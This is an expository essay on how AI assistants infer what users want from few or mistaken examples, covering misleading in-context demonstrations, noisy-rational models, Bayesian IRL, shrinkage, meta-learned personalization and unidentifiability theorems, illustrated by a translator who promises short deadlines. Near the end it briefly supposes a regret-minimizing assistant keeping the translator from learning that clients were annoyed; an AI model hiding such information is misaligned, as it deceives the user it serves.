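A correct example can also do harm if it is too unlike the new case. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews so that "I can say" became "I can't say" before a compliment, and changed the label from positive to negative so that every example was still correct. When all 32 examples were edited this way, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east, did much less damage, so the problem wasn't just a shortage of useful examples. Qiu and colleagues think that a prompt full of negations makes reversing the sentiment look like part of the task.

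The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models in the study were almost unaffected, so scale and newer training seem to help. But a user's examples may mislead a personal assistant even when the user has done nothing wrong. If a translator's past five jobs were all short letters that took two days, the translator would have been right to promise each client two days, but the same promise would be a bad one for a client with a book.

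Models that reason at length before answering can have this problem too. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, worked solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models tended to copy steps from the similar problem even where they didn't apply.

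A model did better when it first wrote down what carried over from the example and then solved the new problem without seeing the worked solution. GPT-4.1 scored 48% on AIME this way, against 34% without any examples. An assistant could make similar notes on the translator's replies before drafting a new one. That might stop it from copying a sentence that only made sense for an earlier client, but the two-day promise would probably still end up in the notes.

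### Repairing an error or granting a wish

Halawi and colleagues treat it as harmful imitation when a model follows permuted labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also gives models flipped labels, for example swapping "hate" and "non-hate", but scores an answer as correct if it follows the swap. By that standard, all of its models succeeded on the tasks that test understanding of a text, including two with little more than a billion parameters. The papers judge the same behaviour differently because the researchers made different assumptions about what the prompt's writer wanted. A user who swaps two labels may have misread the instructions or may want them swapped, and the examples look the same either way.

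A model can also fail to consistently follow either the wrong examples or the labels' usual meaning. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B eight film reviews with flipped labels. The model followed the flipped meaning 52.6% of the time and the usual one 47.4%. That near-even split doesn't help a user who flipped the labels by mistake or one who did so on purpose.

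Small models often do no better when something in the prompt shows that an example is wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which had to choose their next action after an attempted action failed. In five of the six, including the failure in the prompt made the correct action more probable, but in all six it raised the probability of the failed action by more. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites a finding by Camassa and Shiller that models can also stop following an explicit instruction after repeated examples that contradict it, and that standard benchmarks poorly predict which models will. So adding "always quote a realistic date" above the translator's five replies may not be enough.

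The most encouraging results come from current models with reasoning switched on. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, gave models a few numbers scattered around an unknown average and asked for the next number. They also included a description of where the average was likely to be, which was as informative as 36 of the numbers. If the description puts the average at *m*, and the *n* numbers have a mean of *ȳ*, the best prediction is

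(36*m* + *nȳ*) / (36 + *n*).

With *m* = 510 and four numbers averaging 600, this gives 519, so the description counts for much more than the examples. Nguyen and colleagues then told the models that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, and made it wrong that often. Now the best strategy is to rely on the description if the numbers fit it and mostly ignore it if they don't. The unreliable description is worth 5 extra numbers to an ideal predictor, but only 0.3 to one that never checks it against the numbers. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did as well as the ideal predictor. Without reasoning, they got about as much from the description as they would from 1 extra number.

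Those models could discount an unreliable source because they knew how often it was wrong and had reliable examples to check it against. For the translator's assistant, the examples themselves might be wrong. If its prompt also included records of the last few jobs and a warning that the translator sometimes misjudges dates, a reasoning model might well notice that the records conflict with the examples and write "four days". Nguyen and colleagues didn't test mistaken examples, though, so this is a guess. The records would also show only that the two-day promise is false, not whether the translator knew that.

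### Matters of taste

Job records can show how long a translation takes, but there is no similar record of whether an email should start with "Hiya". If four of the translator's emails start with "Hiya" and one starts with "Dear", the "Dear" could be a mistake, or the translator may have been writing to a more formal client. The model can compare that email only with how other people write, which is weak evidence about this translator.

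Models tend to drift towards the way other people write. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and other models five writing samples by each of 400 ordinary authors. The models could partly imitate news articles and emails, but in blogs and forum posts they often fell back on a generic tone, and more samples helped only a little. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a language model contained half as many pronouns as essays they wrote themselves, and more nouns and adjectives. The models' edits also made the writing more formal and less personal.

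Falling back on pre-training, as models do in the result with random labels, protects them from scattered mistakes in a familiar task, but it also makes them ignore the user's unusual preferences.

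## Removing random slips with a noise model and data from other users

An assistant that infers what the translator wants has to allow for mistakes somehow, since otherwise one mistyped date could rule out the right answer. The standard allowance is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(*a*) = exp(β*V*(*a*)) / Σ_b exp(β*V*(*b*)).

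Here *V*(*a*) is the value of action *a* to the person, and the sum covers all the actions they could have chosen. β describes how reliably they pick the best one. When β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. With only two actions, the probability of choosing the better one is σ(β × the difference in value), the same kind of formula that DPO applies to pairs of texts.

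### One short promise or four

Bayesian IRL combines this model with a prior, which assigns each candidate reward function a probability before any behaviour is observed. It multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability it gives each observed action, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about what the translator values. The first is punctuality, so "four days" is worth 1 and "two days" is worth 0. The second is winning the job, so these values are reversed. Both hypotheses start at 50%. Each two-day promise multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by e^β, and each four-day promise divides them by e^β. The table shows the resulting probability that the translator values winning the job.

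| Two-day promises out of five | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 99.3% | above 99.999% |

The model handles a single slip well. If only one reply in five promises two days, the translator still almost certainly values punctuality under the model. But the translator promised two days in four of the five replies, and at β = 3 that makes the odds about 8,100 to 1 that the translator values winning the job instead. The candidates don't include a translator who wants to be punctual and sincerely believes that the work takes two days, so the model can only treat the pattern as a wish to win jobs or as four separate slips. If the same pattern continued for twenty replies, the odds would be about 163,000 to 1 even at β = 1.

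### Measuring how careless someone is

Much earlier work set β to 1 for everyone. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured it by telling people which reward function to aim for, recording what they did, and choosing the β that made those actions most probable. The translator could similarly write ten practice replies in which only being on time matters. If nine of them say "four days", the best-fitting β is log 9, or about 2.2.

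A translator who believes the job takes two days would write "two days" in most of the practice replies too. The best-fitting β would then be zero, and the assistant would treat the dates as no evidence about what the translator wants. That's better than drawing a confident wrong conclusion, but it leaves the assistant with only its prior.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulations where someone moves around a grid of coloured cells and a system has to infer which colours they like. When the simulated people were careless, the measured β worked much better than a default of 1, and about as well as the true value. Measuring β took 20 practice responses and inferring the reward took only five real ones, so a user who is willing to provide five emails might not want to provide the practice responses too. In a study with seven people, where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult,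 measuring β again helped the system learn from demonstrations. It made no difference when people only had to choose the better of two paths, because they did that almost perfectly.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the translator values punctuality and the true β is 1. In about one in eight sets of five replies, most of the replies will be slips. If three are slips, an assistant that knows β puts the odds at 2.7 to 1 in favor of the wrong conclusion, while one that assumes β = 3 puts them at 20 to 1. Too low a β makes the assistant hesitate, but it can still act on its best guess. Measuring β also helped with some simulated biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with optimism, the simulated bias closest to the translator's.

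Without practice tasks, β is hard to work out because only the product of β and the values affects behaviour. A careful translator with a mild preference (β = 3 and values 1/3 apart) acts exactly like a careless one with a strong preference (β = 1 and values 1 apart). *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) divides its estimate of the product by an estimate of each person's β, so any error in β carries over into the preferences. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead requires the weights that a user puts on different qualities to add up to one. This fixes the scale, so the method can infer the weights and the amount of noise together.

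Treating β as uncertain also helps. Suppose the assistant thinks the translator is equally likely to be careful (β = 3) or to write dates at random (β = 0). The four short promises out of five then favour winning the job by only 2.2 to 1, instead of 8,100 to 1, because random dates would explain the replies nearly as well.

β can vary across the things a person does. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering it for judgments where a cognitive bias is likely, though this requires somebody to know in advance where the biases are. An assistant could use a low β for the translator's delivery dates, which people are known to misjudge, and a high one for greetings. With β = 0.2 for dates, the odds for winning the job would be 1.8 to 1.

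### When the prior outweighs the examples

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, taught a system to play simple grid games from a few demonstrations. They represented each policy as a combination of short programs that check something about the board, such as whether the cell next to a click is empty. Their prior favoured policies with few, short programs. The system learned a winning policy in each of the six games from five or fewer demonstrations. In the two games where they also tested ordinary neural networks, the networks needed between 100 and 5,000.

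Silver and colleagues then added mistakes to demonstrations of Nim, a game in which players take matchsticks from two piles and a single wrong move loses. The learner got between 2 and 16 demonstrations, and each move had a 20% chance of being random. The random clicks could land anywhere on the grid in one version and always landed on a matchstick in the other, which they call correlated noise. The learner modeled the demonstrator as following some policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise clicking at random.

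With ε = 0, the learner did badly on the noisy demonstrations because it couldn't find any policy that fitted every move. With a high ε, it settled on a policy that was too simple and treated every move that didn't fit as noise. A very small ε worked consistently for both kinds of noise, even though it was far below the true rate. The noise model helped mainly by preventing one bad move from eliminating a good policy. But even the correlated mistakes landed on a random matchstick each time, so the experiment doesn't cover a demonstrator who keeps making the same wrong move.

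Ghosal and colleagues recommend assuming too much noise rather than too little, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two cases use different priors. Their prior treats all reward functions as equally likely, so a learner that discounts the examples stays uncertain. The prior for Nim strongly favours simple policies, so a learner that discounts the examples confidently picks a simple policy that loses. This matters for personal assistants because their priors usually come from other people, so an assistant that attributes too much of a user's behaviour to noise will treat that user like everyone else.

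### Pulling one user towards the average

Suppose an assistant has learned from other translators that 19 in 20 value punctuality more than winning a job. At β = 1, four short promises out of five multiply the odds in favor of winning the job by about 20, which makes the two explanations about equally likely. Eight short promises out of ten multiply the odds by 403, which puts winning the job ahead by 21 to 1, so the prior delays this conclusion but doesn't prevent it.

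For quantities, such as a number of days or the length of an email, there is a simple formula called Gaussian shrinkage. It assumes that slips follow a bell curve around each user's preference, and that preferences follow a bell curve around the average for all users. If a user's *n* examples have a mean of *x̄* and the average for all users is μ, the best estimate of the user's preference is

(*k*μ + *nx̄*) / (*k* + *n*),

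where *k* is the variance of the slips divided by the variance of preferences between users. The average user therefore counts as *k* extra examples, much as the written description in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment counted as 36 extra numbers. If slips are typically one day and users typically differ from the average by half a day, *k* is 1/0.25 = 4.

The translator's five promises have a mean of 2.4 days. If translators on average prefer to promise four days for jobs like these, the estimate is (4 × 4 + 5 × 2.4)/9, or about 3.1 days.

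If the translator's errors were random, they would tend to cancel out, as in the robot experiments. The typical error in the mean, *x̄*, would fall from 0.45 days with five replies to 0.1 with a hundred. But a systematic bias stays in *x̄*, and the weight of *x̄* in the estimate, *n*/(*k* + *n*), grows with the number of examples. The table shows what happens if the translator's promises keep averaging 2.4 days.

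| Replies | Estimate (days) | If the translator wants to promise four days | If the translator wants to promise 2.4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.9 too short | 0.7 too long |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.3 too short | 0.3 too long |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 too short | 0.1 too long |

More emails make the assistant worse when the translator is biased. They help when a user means what they write, but with only a few emails the assistant "corrects" something that wasn't wrong. For example, if the translator likes emails of 40 words and the average user likes 120, the assistant would aim for 76 words with the same *k* and five examples. The formula treats a short email and a short deadline the same way, although the email's length is a matter of taste and the deadline may be a mistake.

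The average may also be biased. Since the planning fallacy is common, an assistant that learns from other translators' promises might take three days as the norm instead of four. Its estimate from the five replies would then be 2.7 days. Using data on how long those translators' jobs actually took, rather than on what they promised, would avoid this bias.

Marketing researchers have long used a version of shrinkage called hierarchical Bayes, because one shopper rarely buys enough to reveal their tastes. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, Liu and Zhang (2026) used yogurt purchases to compare it with a neural network pretrained on artificial tables of data. The network predicted purchases better overall, and its lead was largest for shoppers with 10 to 40 recorded purchases. According to Liu and Zhang, this is the range where shrinkage most distorts the estimates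 for unusual shoppers. Even 10 examples is more than most users would give an assistant.

Using several averages instead of one can reduce this distortion. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) learns a mixture of user types from earlier sessions, then places a new user among them based on their choices between teaching styles. If one type of user writes short emails, the estimate for the translator can be pulled towards 40 words instead of 120. *P-GenRM* (2026), a model that judges which response a user would prefer, similarly uses prototypes drawn from other users. With three examples per user, 50 prototypes raised its accuracy from 72.7% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 65.3% to 67.5% on another. The distortion remains for users who resemble none of the types.

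### Learning how to adapt to a new user

Language models have too many parameters for anyone to write a sensible prior by hand. Several methods instead use meta-learning, which trains a model on data from many users to prepare it to adapt to a new user.

FSPO, short for few-shot preference optimization, does this through the prompt. Each training step puts a few of one user's choices between pairs of answers in the prompt, then trains the model to favour the answer that the same user chose for a different question. A new user provides a few choices, and the model adapts without further training. In a variant, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer.

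*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model on more than a million choices by synthetic users. On general questions from 1,500 such users, its answers beat the original model's 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% with the written description. The original model scored 90.9% when given the user's true description. Fifty real people preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning 72% of the time. The questions were about harmless matters such as hobbies and travel.

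The synthetic users rarely slipped, however. Singh and colleagues discarded choices that changed when they swapped the order of the answers, and they added detail to the user descriptions until the choices became consistent. This reduced the entropy of the choices, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13, where 0.69 would be a coin flip. For example, they treat a user's preference for vegan cakes in one choice and steakhouses in another as an inconsistency to fix, though a real person might like both. Training on such consistent users seems to transfer to real ones, but it gives the model little opportunity to learn that a single choice could be a mistake. They describe a user's *N* choices as an *N*-bit code, and one slip changes it to a different user's code.

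P-GenRM's accuracy rose from 59.8% with one example per user to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth made no difference. The P-GenRM paper suggests that a single choice may be a one-off, and that it takes about three to see whether a user is consistent.

Meta reward modeling learns a reward function for each user instead of changing the answers directly. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write the reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions (two in their experiments). Every user starts with the same weights *w*₀, and the system adapts them by taking a small step:

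*w*_user = *w*₀ − α∇*L*(*w*₀),

where *L* is the error on that user's examples, ∇*L* is the direction in which it increases fastest, and α is the size of the step. Training adjusts *w*₀ and the shared functions so that, after this step, the reward predicts the user's other choices well. Because the step is small, users stay fairly close to the common starting point, which has much the same effect as shrinkage.

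On PRISM, a dataset of people from 75 countries choosing between chatbot responses, the method predicted 64.9% of choices correctly, slightly more than the 64.4% for a single model that ignored who the user was. A newer underlying model raised the method's accuracy to 65.3%. Training put extra weight on the users who were hardest to predict, but accuracy for the worst tenth of users was still only about 38%, which is lower than guessing. Some of that is chance, because each user had few test choices and some users would score low by luck alone. But a common starting point may also be wrong for people with unusual tastes.

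LatentPersonal, the method in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, represents each user with a short list of numbers, *z*. A network computes *z* from the user's examples, and *z* controls a LoRA adapter that all users share. An adapter normally changes the model's weights by a product of two small matrices, *BA*. LatentPersonal changes them by *B* diag(*z*) *A*, so each number in *z* scales one part of the change.

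During training, a penalty pulls *z* towards a bell curve centred on zero, where the adapter changes nothing. *z* moves away from zero only if the examples improve predictions of the user's other responses enough to outweigh the penalty. Removing the penalty lowered the word overlap between the generated and real responses from 0.42 to 0.27 with one example, so the method relies heavily on this shrinkage. The method also did worse when it used one user's *z* for another user, or an average *z* for everyone, which suggests that *z* captures something individual. On the same dataset, the overlap was no higher with eight examples than with one, although a separate score for personalization rose slightly.

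### Whether users differ enough

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested how much the individual part of a user's weights contributes. They gave each user weights *w̄* + δ, where *w̄* is shared by all users and δ is specific to one. They found no reliable benefit from δ on PRISM or on Community Alignment, another large dataset of people's choices. Removing δ from a model trained on Community Alignment changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When they learned a δ for new users from five choices each, predictions were about 1.2 points worse than with *w̄* alone, because δ fitted the noise in those choices.

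The method can find individual preferences when they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that real preferences could be weaker or take a form their model can't express. Personalization may still be worthwhile for tasks like writing email, where people can disagree much more than they do about which chatbot answer is better. But the results suggest that with five noisy examples, an assistant should sometimes use the average user's preferences.

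*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a condition under which data from many users is good enough to personalize efficiently. It assumes that all users judge responses by the same features but give them different weights, and that the system knows neither the features nor the weights at the start. Regret is the value a user loses when the system recommends something other than the best response. Kang proves that if the users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. If they aren't, then for any learning method in a broad class there is a case where regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

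"Diverse enough" means that the users' weights, taken together, cover every feature that could change which response is best. Suppose the features are warmth and punctuality, and every user weights them equally. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two. If the system overrated a reply's warmth and underrated its punctuality by the same amount, their choices wouldn't reveal the error, however many users there were. Adding some users who care mostly about warmth would expose it.

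Logarithmic growth is slow, because the logarithm only doubles between a thousand interactions and a million. In a simulation with ten diverse users, Kang found that nearly all the regret came early, but the simulation ran for 400,000 rounds, so even the early part can take one person a long time. The theorem also assumes that users make noisy-rational choices and that each request has one clearly best response.

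Diversity also can't correct a bias, because Kang's theory defines the best response by the reward that explains the users' choices. If the translator reliably prefers drafts that promise two days, an assistant that always writes "two days" has zero regret.

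## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a mistake from a preference

More data from the translator or other users can average out slips, but it can't show whether the short dates are a mistake. Part of the difficulty would remain even if the translator made no mistakes, because perfect behaviour also fits many reward functions.

### What a perfect demonstrator leaves open

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of four outcomes worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 makes them worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but a person who maximizes reward still makes the same choices. Adding a constant changes every outcome's value by the same amount, and rescaling only changes the units, like switching from dollars to cents. A reward function that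 gives every outcome the same value also fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe a less obvious change, potential shaping, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, and change the reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ by action *a* to

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

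where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. Suppose that γ is 1 and that the translator gets 10 points for delivering a job and nothing before that. Let Φ be 5 while a job is under way and zero before and after. The translator now gets 5 points for winning the job and 5 for delivering it, while abandoning it halfway earns 5 points and then loses them again. Every course of action has the same total as before, so the best one is the same too. Apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is safe in every possible environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where one already knows certain things about how the environment works.

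These ambiguities don't change the advice an assistant would give, but others do once conditions change. Suppose a promise of two days wins the job half the time, and a promise of four days is worth 4 points whatever happens. If winning the job is worth 10 points and losing it nothing, promising two days is worth 5 on average. If the translator would rather have the week off, so that losing the job is worth 10 and winning it nothing, the average is also 5. The translator promises two days in both cases. But if two-day promises start to win nine jobs in ten, they are worth 9 points under the first reward function and only 1 under the second.

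Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the demonstrator is noisy-rational, potential shaping and this kind of shift between outcomes are the only ambiguities. The inferred reward function therefore ranks every policy correctly in the environment the data came from, but this is not guaranteed in any other environment, even a slightly different one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that behaviour gives no information about rewards for events that never occur.

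Watching the same person in several environments helps. If the translator keeps promising two days after those promises start to win more jobs, the translator wasn't hoping for a week off. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much one environment leaves open for a demonstrator whose choices are noisy in a known way. With *n* situations and *k* actions, a reward function that depends only on the situation and the action consists of *nk* numbers. A policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1), because its probabilities must add up to one in each situation. That leaves *n* numbers free, and every reward function that fits has the form

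*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)],

where λ is the amount of noise, E is the average over what happens next, and *v*(*s*) is how good it is to be in situation *s*. Any choice of *v* fits the policy equally well. But a *v* that works in one environment usually fails in another, so two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant. One person can supply both, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, if circumstances change while the person's wants stay the same.

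An observer who can design the environments needs few of them. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst outcomes, then offer the person a choice between each remaining outcome and a gamble on those two. If someone is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of the worst, the outcome is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Estimates from a single environment can be much less accurate. In a simulated grid with one square worth 10 points and five worth 1, the best single-environment method that Amin and Singh tried had an error of more than 5 points.

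All these methods require the observer to know how the person turns wants into choices. For example, a translator who misjudges how long work takes may do so in every market, and would also misjudge any gamble that depends on finishing on time.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn without knowing the planner, the function *p* that turns a reward function *R* into a policy π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce π for any input. For instance, the translator might want to lose every client but have a planner that produces friendly replies with short dates regardless.

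Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer who knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. That observer can already predict the person perfectly, so more examples wouldn't help it separate mistakes from preferences. An assistant with five emails has the same problem and also has to guess most of the policy.

They then ask whether an assistant could at least limit the damage. Let Reg(π, *R*) be the regret of a policy, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for *R*. For any policy π that the assistant might follow,

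max_R Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, *R*).

So whatever the assistant does, under some reward function it loses at least half of the most any assistant could lose under any reward function. Suppose one date is worth 1 point to the translator and the other −1, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it always writes "two days", it may lose 2 points, the most any assistant can lose. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point on average whichever date the translator prefers, and no other policy has a better worst case.

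Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound for an agent that sees a corrupted version of its reward. A reviewer pointed this out when Armstrong and Mindermann submitted an earlier draft to a conference, and advised them to put more emphasis on their argument about simplicity.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

It isn't surprising that any reward function can fit the behaviour when every planner is allowed. Scientists also face endless theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out a translator who wants to lose clients but writes charming emails by accident. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They describe three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function, which fit the behaviour perfectly but are useless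 as an account of what the person wants. The table adds a sensible pair for the translator and its reverse.

| Planner | Reward function | What the assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed replies | Zero for everything | No reply is better than any other |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the translator writes, 0 for anything else | The replies are already perfect |
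| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the translator writes, 0 for anything else | Any other reply would be better |
| Aims for the reward but believes that jobs take two days | Positive for accurate dates | The reply should say "four days" |
| Aims for the opposite of the reward, with the same false belief | Negative for accurate dates | The reply should give a wrong date |

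The first three pairs are simple because they can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy. These degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the simplest. A sensible pair also has to specify how biased the person is in each situation. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would specify how strong the effect is for chocolate and for wine, and why the two differ. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones.

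Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Measuring only the reward function's simplicity favours the one that is zero everywhere, and measuring only the planner's favours the one that picks the highest immediate reward. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, though for two of them the argument needs an extra assumption about what planners can take as input.

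The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. They answer that any reasonable language can express operations such as negation, or picking the largest of several numbers, in a few instructions. That seems fair, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

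A more serious gap is that the sensible pair may be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people act by pursuing wants in a flawed way, a short program for the policy might have to contain both the wants and the flaws. Any degenerate pair built from that policy would contain them too, and would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann counter that biases involve a lot of detail, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for separating wants from flaws. These points show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. That claim, which they call a conjecture, is the weakest part of their case.

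This objection doesn't rule out the reversed pair. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2020), Daniel Filan asked how one could distinguish a person who acts perfectly from one who does the worst possible thing by the opposite reward function. The researcher Rohin Shah agreed that one can't without further assumptions. If the planner −*p* is defined by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so negating both the planner and the reward function turns any explanation into its opposite without changing the behaviour. The version without the minus signs isn't always the sensible one, because a program could store how much the person dislikes each outcome and pick the smallest number.

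A single assumption rules out the reversed pair, for example that people tend to get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. Anyone building an assistant would readily assume this. But in the translator's case, several sensible explanations still remain.

### Two translators with the same replies

One of these explanations is that the translator wants to quote an accurate date but believes jobs take two days. Another is that the translator knows they take four days and wants to win the job. Suppose the translator chooses noisily in both cases, with β = log 4 (about 1.39).

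If the translator wants accuracy, an accurate date is worth 1 and an inaccurate one 0. Because of the false belief, "two days" looks better by 1, so the translator writes it with probability σ(log 4) = 0.8. If the translator wants to win the job, a date that helps is worth 1 and one that doesn't is worth 0. "Two days" is again better by 1, so its probability is also 0.8. Under both explanations, the probability of the five replies in the order they came is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%.

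The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which leaves the prior odds unchanged. If the assistant starts with odds of three to one in favour of a false belief over a wish to win jobs, the odds will still be three to one however many replies it sees.

Behaviour also cannot separate a bias from a harmful preference. Suppose the translator knows the truth and wants the client to plan around a false date. If misleading the client is worth 1 to the translator and telling the truth is worth 0, "two days" is again better by 1 and has the same probability. The choice depends only on this difference, which could come from a false belief about how good the replies are or from a wish that changes how good they are. An observer can therefore assume either one and make the same predictions.

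In practice, showing these translators records of past jobs would give good evidence of which of them is mistaken. One with a false belief should start promising four days, while one who wants to win jobs or mislead clients should carry on as before. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even if the observer already knows what the translator would do after seeing the records. A translator who switches to four days might have wanted to win jobs all along, but dislike repeating a date that someone has just shown to be false. To favour the explanation that the translator was mistaken, one has to assume that people update their beliefs when they see evidence and that seeing the records doesn't change what they want. These are reasonable assumptions, but they don't come from the translator's behaviour.

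### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described the difficulty earlier, without a theorem. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers even this version far from solved.

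A perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces what the person does, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of their errors to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy, the usual standard for improving a model, can't be used to choose the error model, because two ways of dividing behaviour into wants and errors can make identical predictions.

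Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is about right. Inferring goals can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for running a company. In an email, a simple error model is probably good enough for typos, but it is much less safe for a delivery date, which depends on how the translator plans work, deals with clients and thinks about honesty.

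Armstrong and Mindermann call what an observer has to add "normative assumptions", and compare the problem to Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. In a series of posts called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines these as assumptions that distinguish between planner–reward pairs that produce the same policy. People make them all the time. For example, paying more after seeing a high number could reflect either a bias or a true preference, but as Armstrong points out in one of the posts, nearly everyone agrees that this behaviour, known as anchoring, is a bias.

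Armstrong's main example is the assumption that people who express regret are often right. If the translator says "I should never have promised two days", that would count as evidence of a mistake. Combined with a preference for simple explanations, the assumption rules out some pairs. But people also express regret out of politeness, or regret a good decision that turned out badly, so *Normative assumptions* suggests asking them when their regret is genuine and assuming that those answers are correct. It also warns against relying on regret alone, which could produce a system that simply minimizes regret. Such an assistant might keep the translator from learning that clients were annoyed.

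An added assumption can also be a numerical limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that someone has set these limits, and keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within them. With enough varied demonstrators and accurate limits, the method can recover the reward functions under which an ideal demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to that ideal.

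For the translator alone, suppose the rewards for the two dates are positive and add up to 1. If "four days" is better by an amount *g*, the translator's policy loses 0.8*g*, because it picks the worse date 80% of the time. A declared limit of 0.2 on this loss means *g* can be at most 0.25, which rules out a strong preference for four days. A limit of 0.8 rules out nothing. To set the limit, someone must already know how badly the translator's replies serve the translator's own aims, which is what the assistant was trying to find out.

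Evolution shaped human minds, and many biases may be efficient shortcuts for people with limited time to think. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory narrow down the possible planners, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also require people's goals to roughly match what evolution selects for, and they clearly don't, since many people use contraception.

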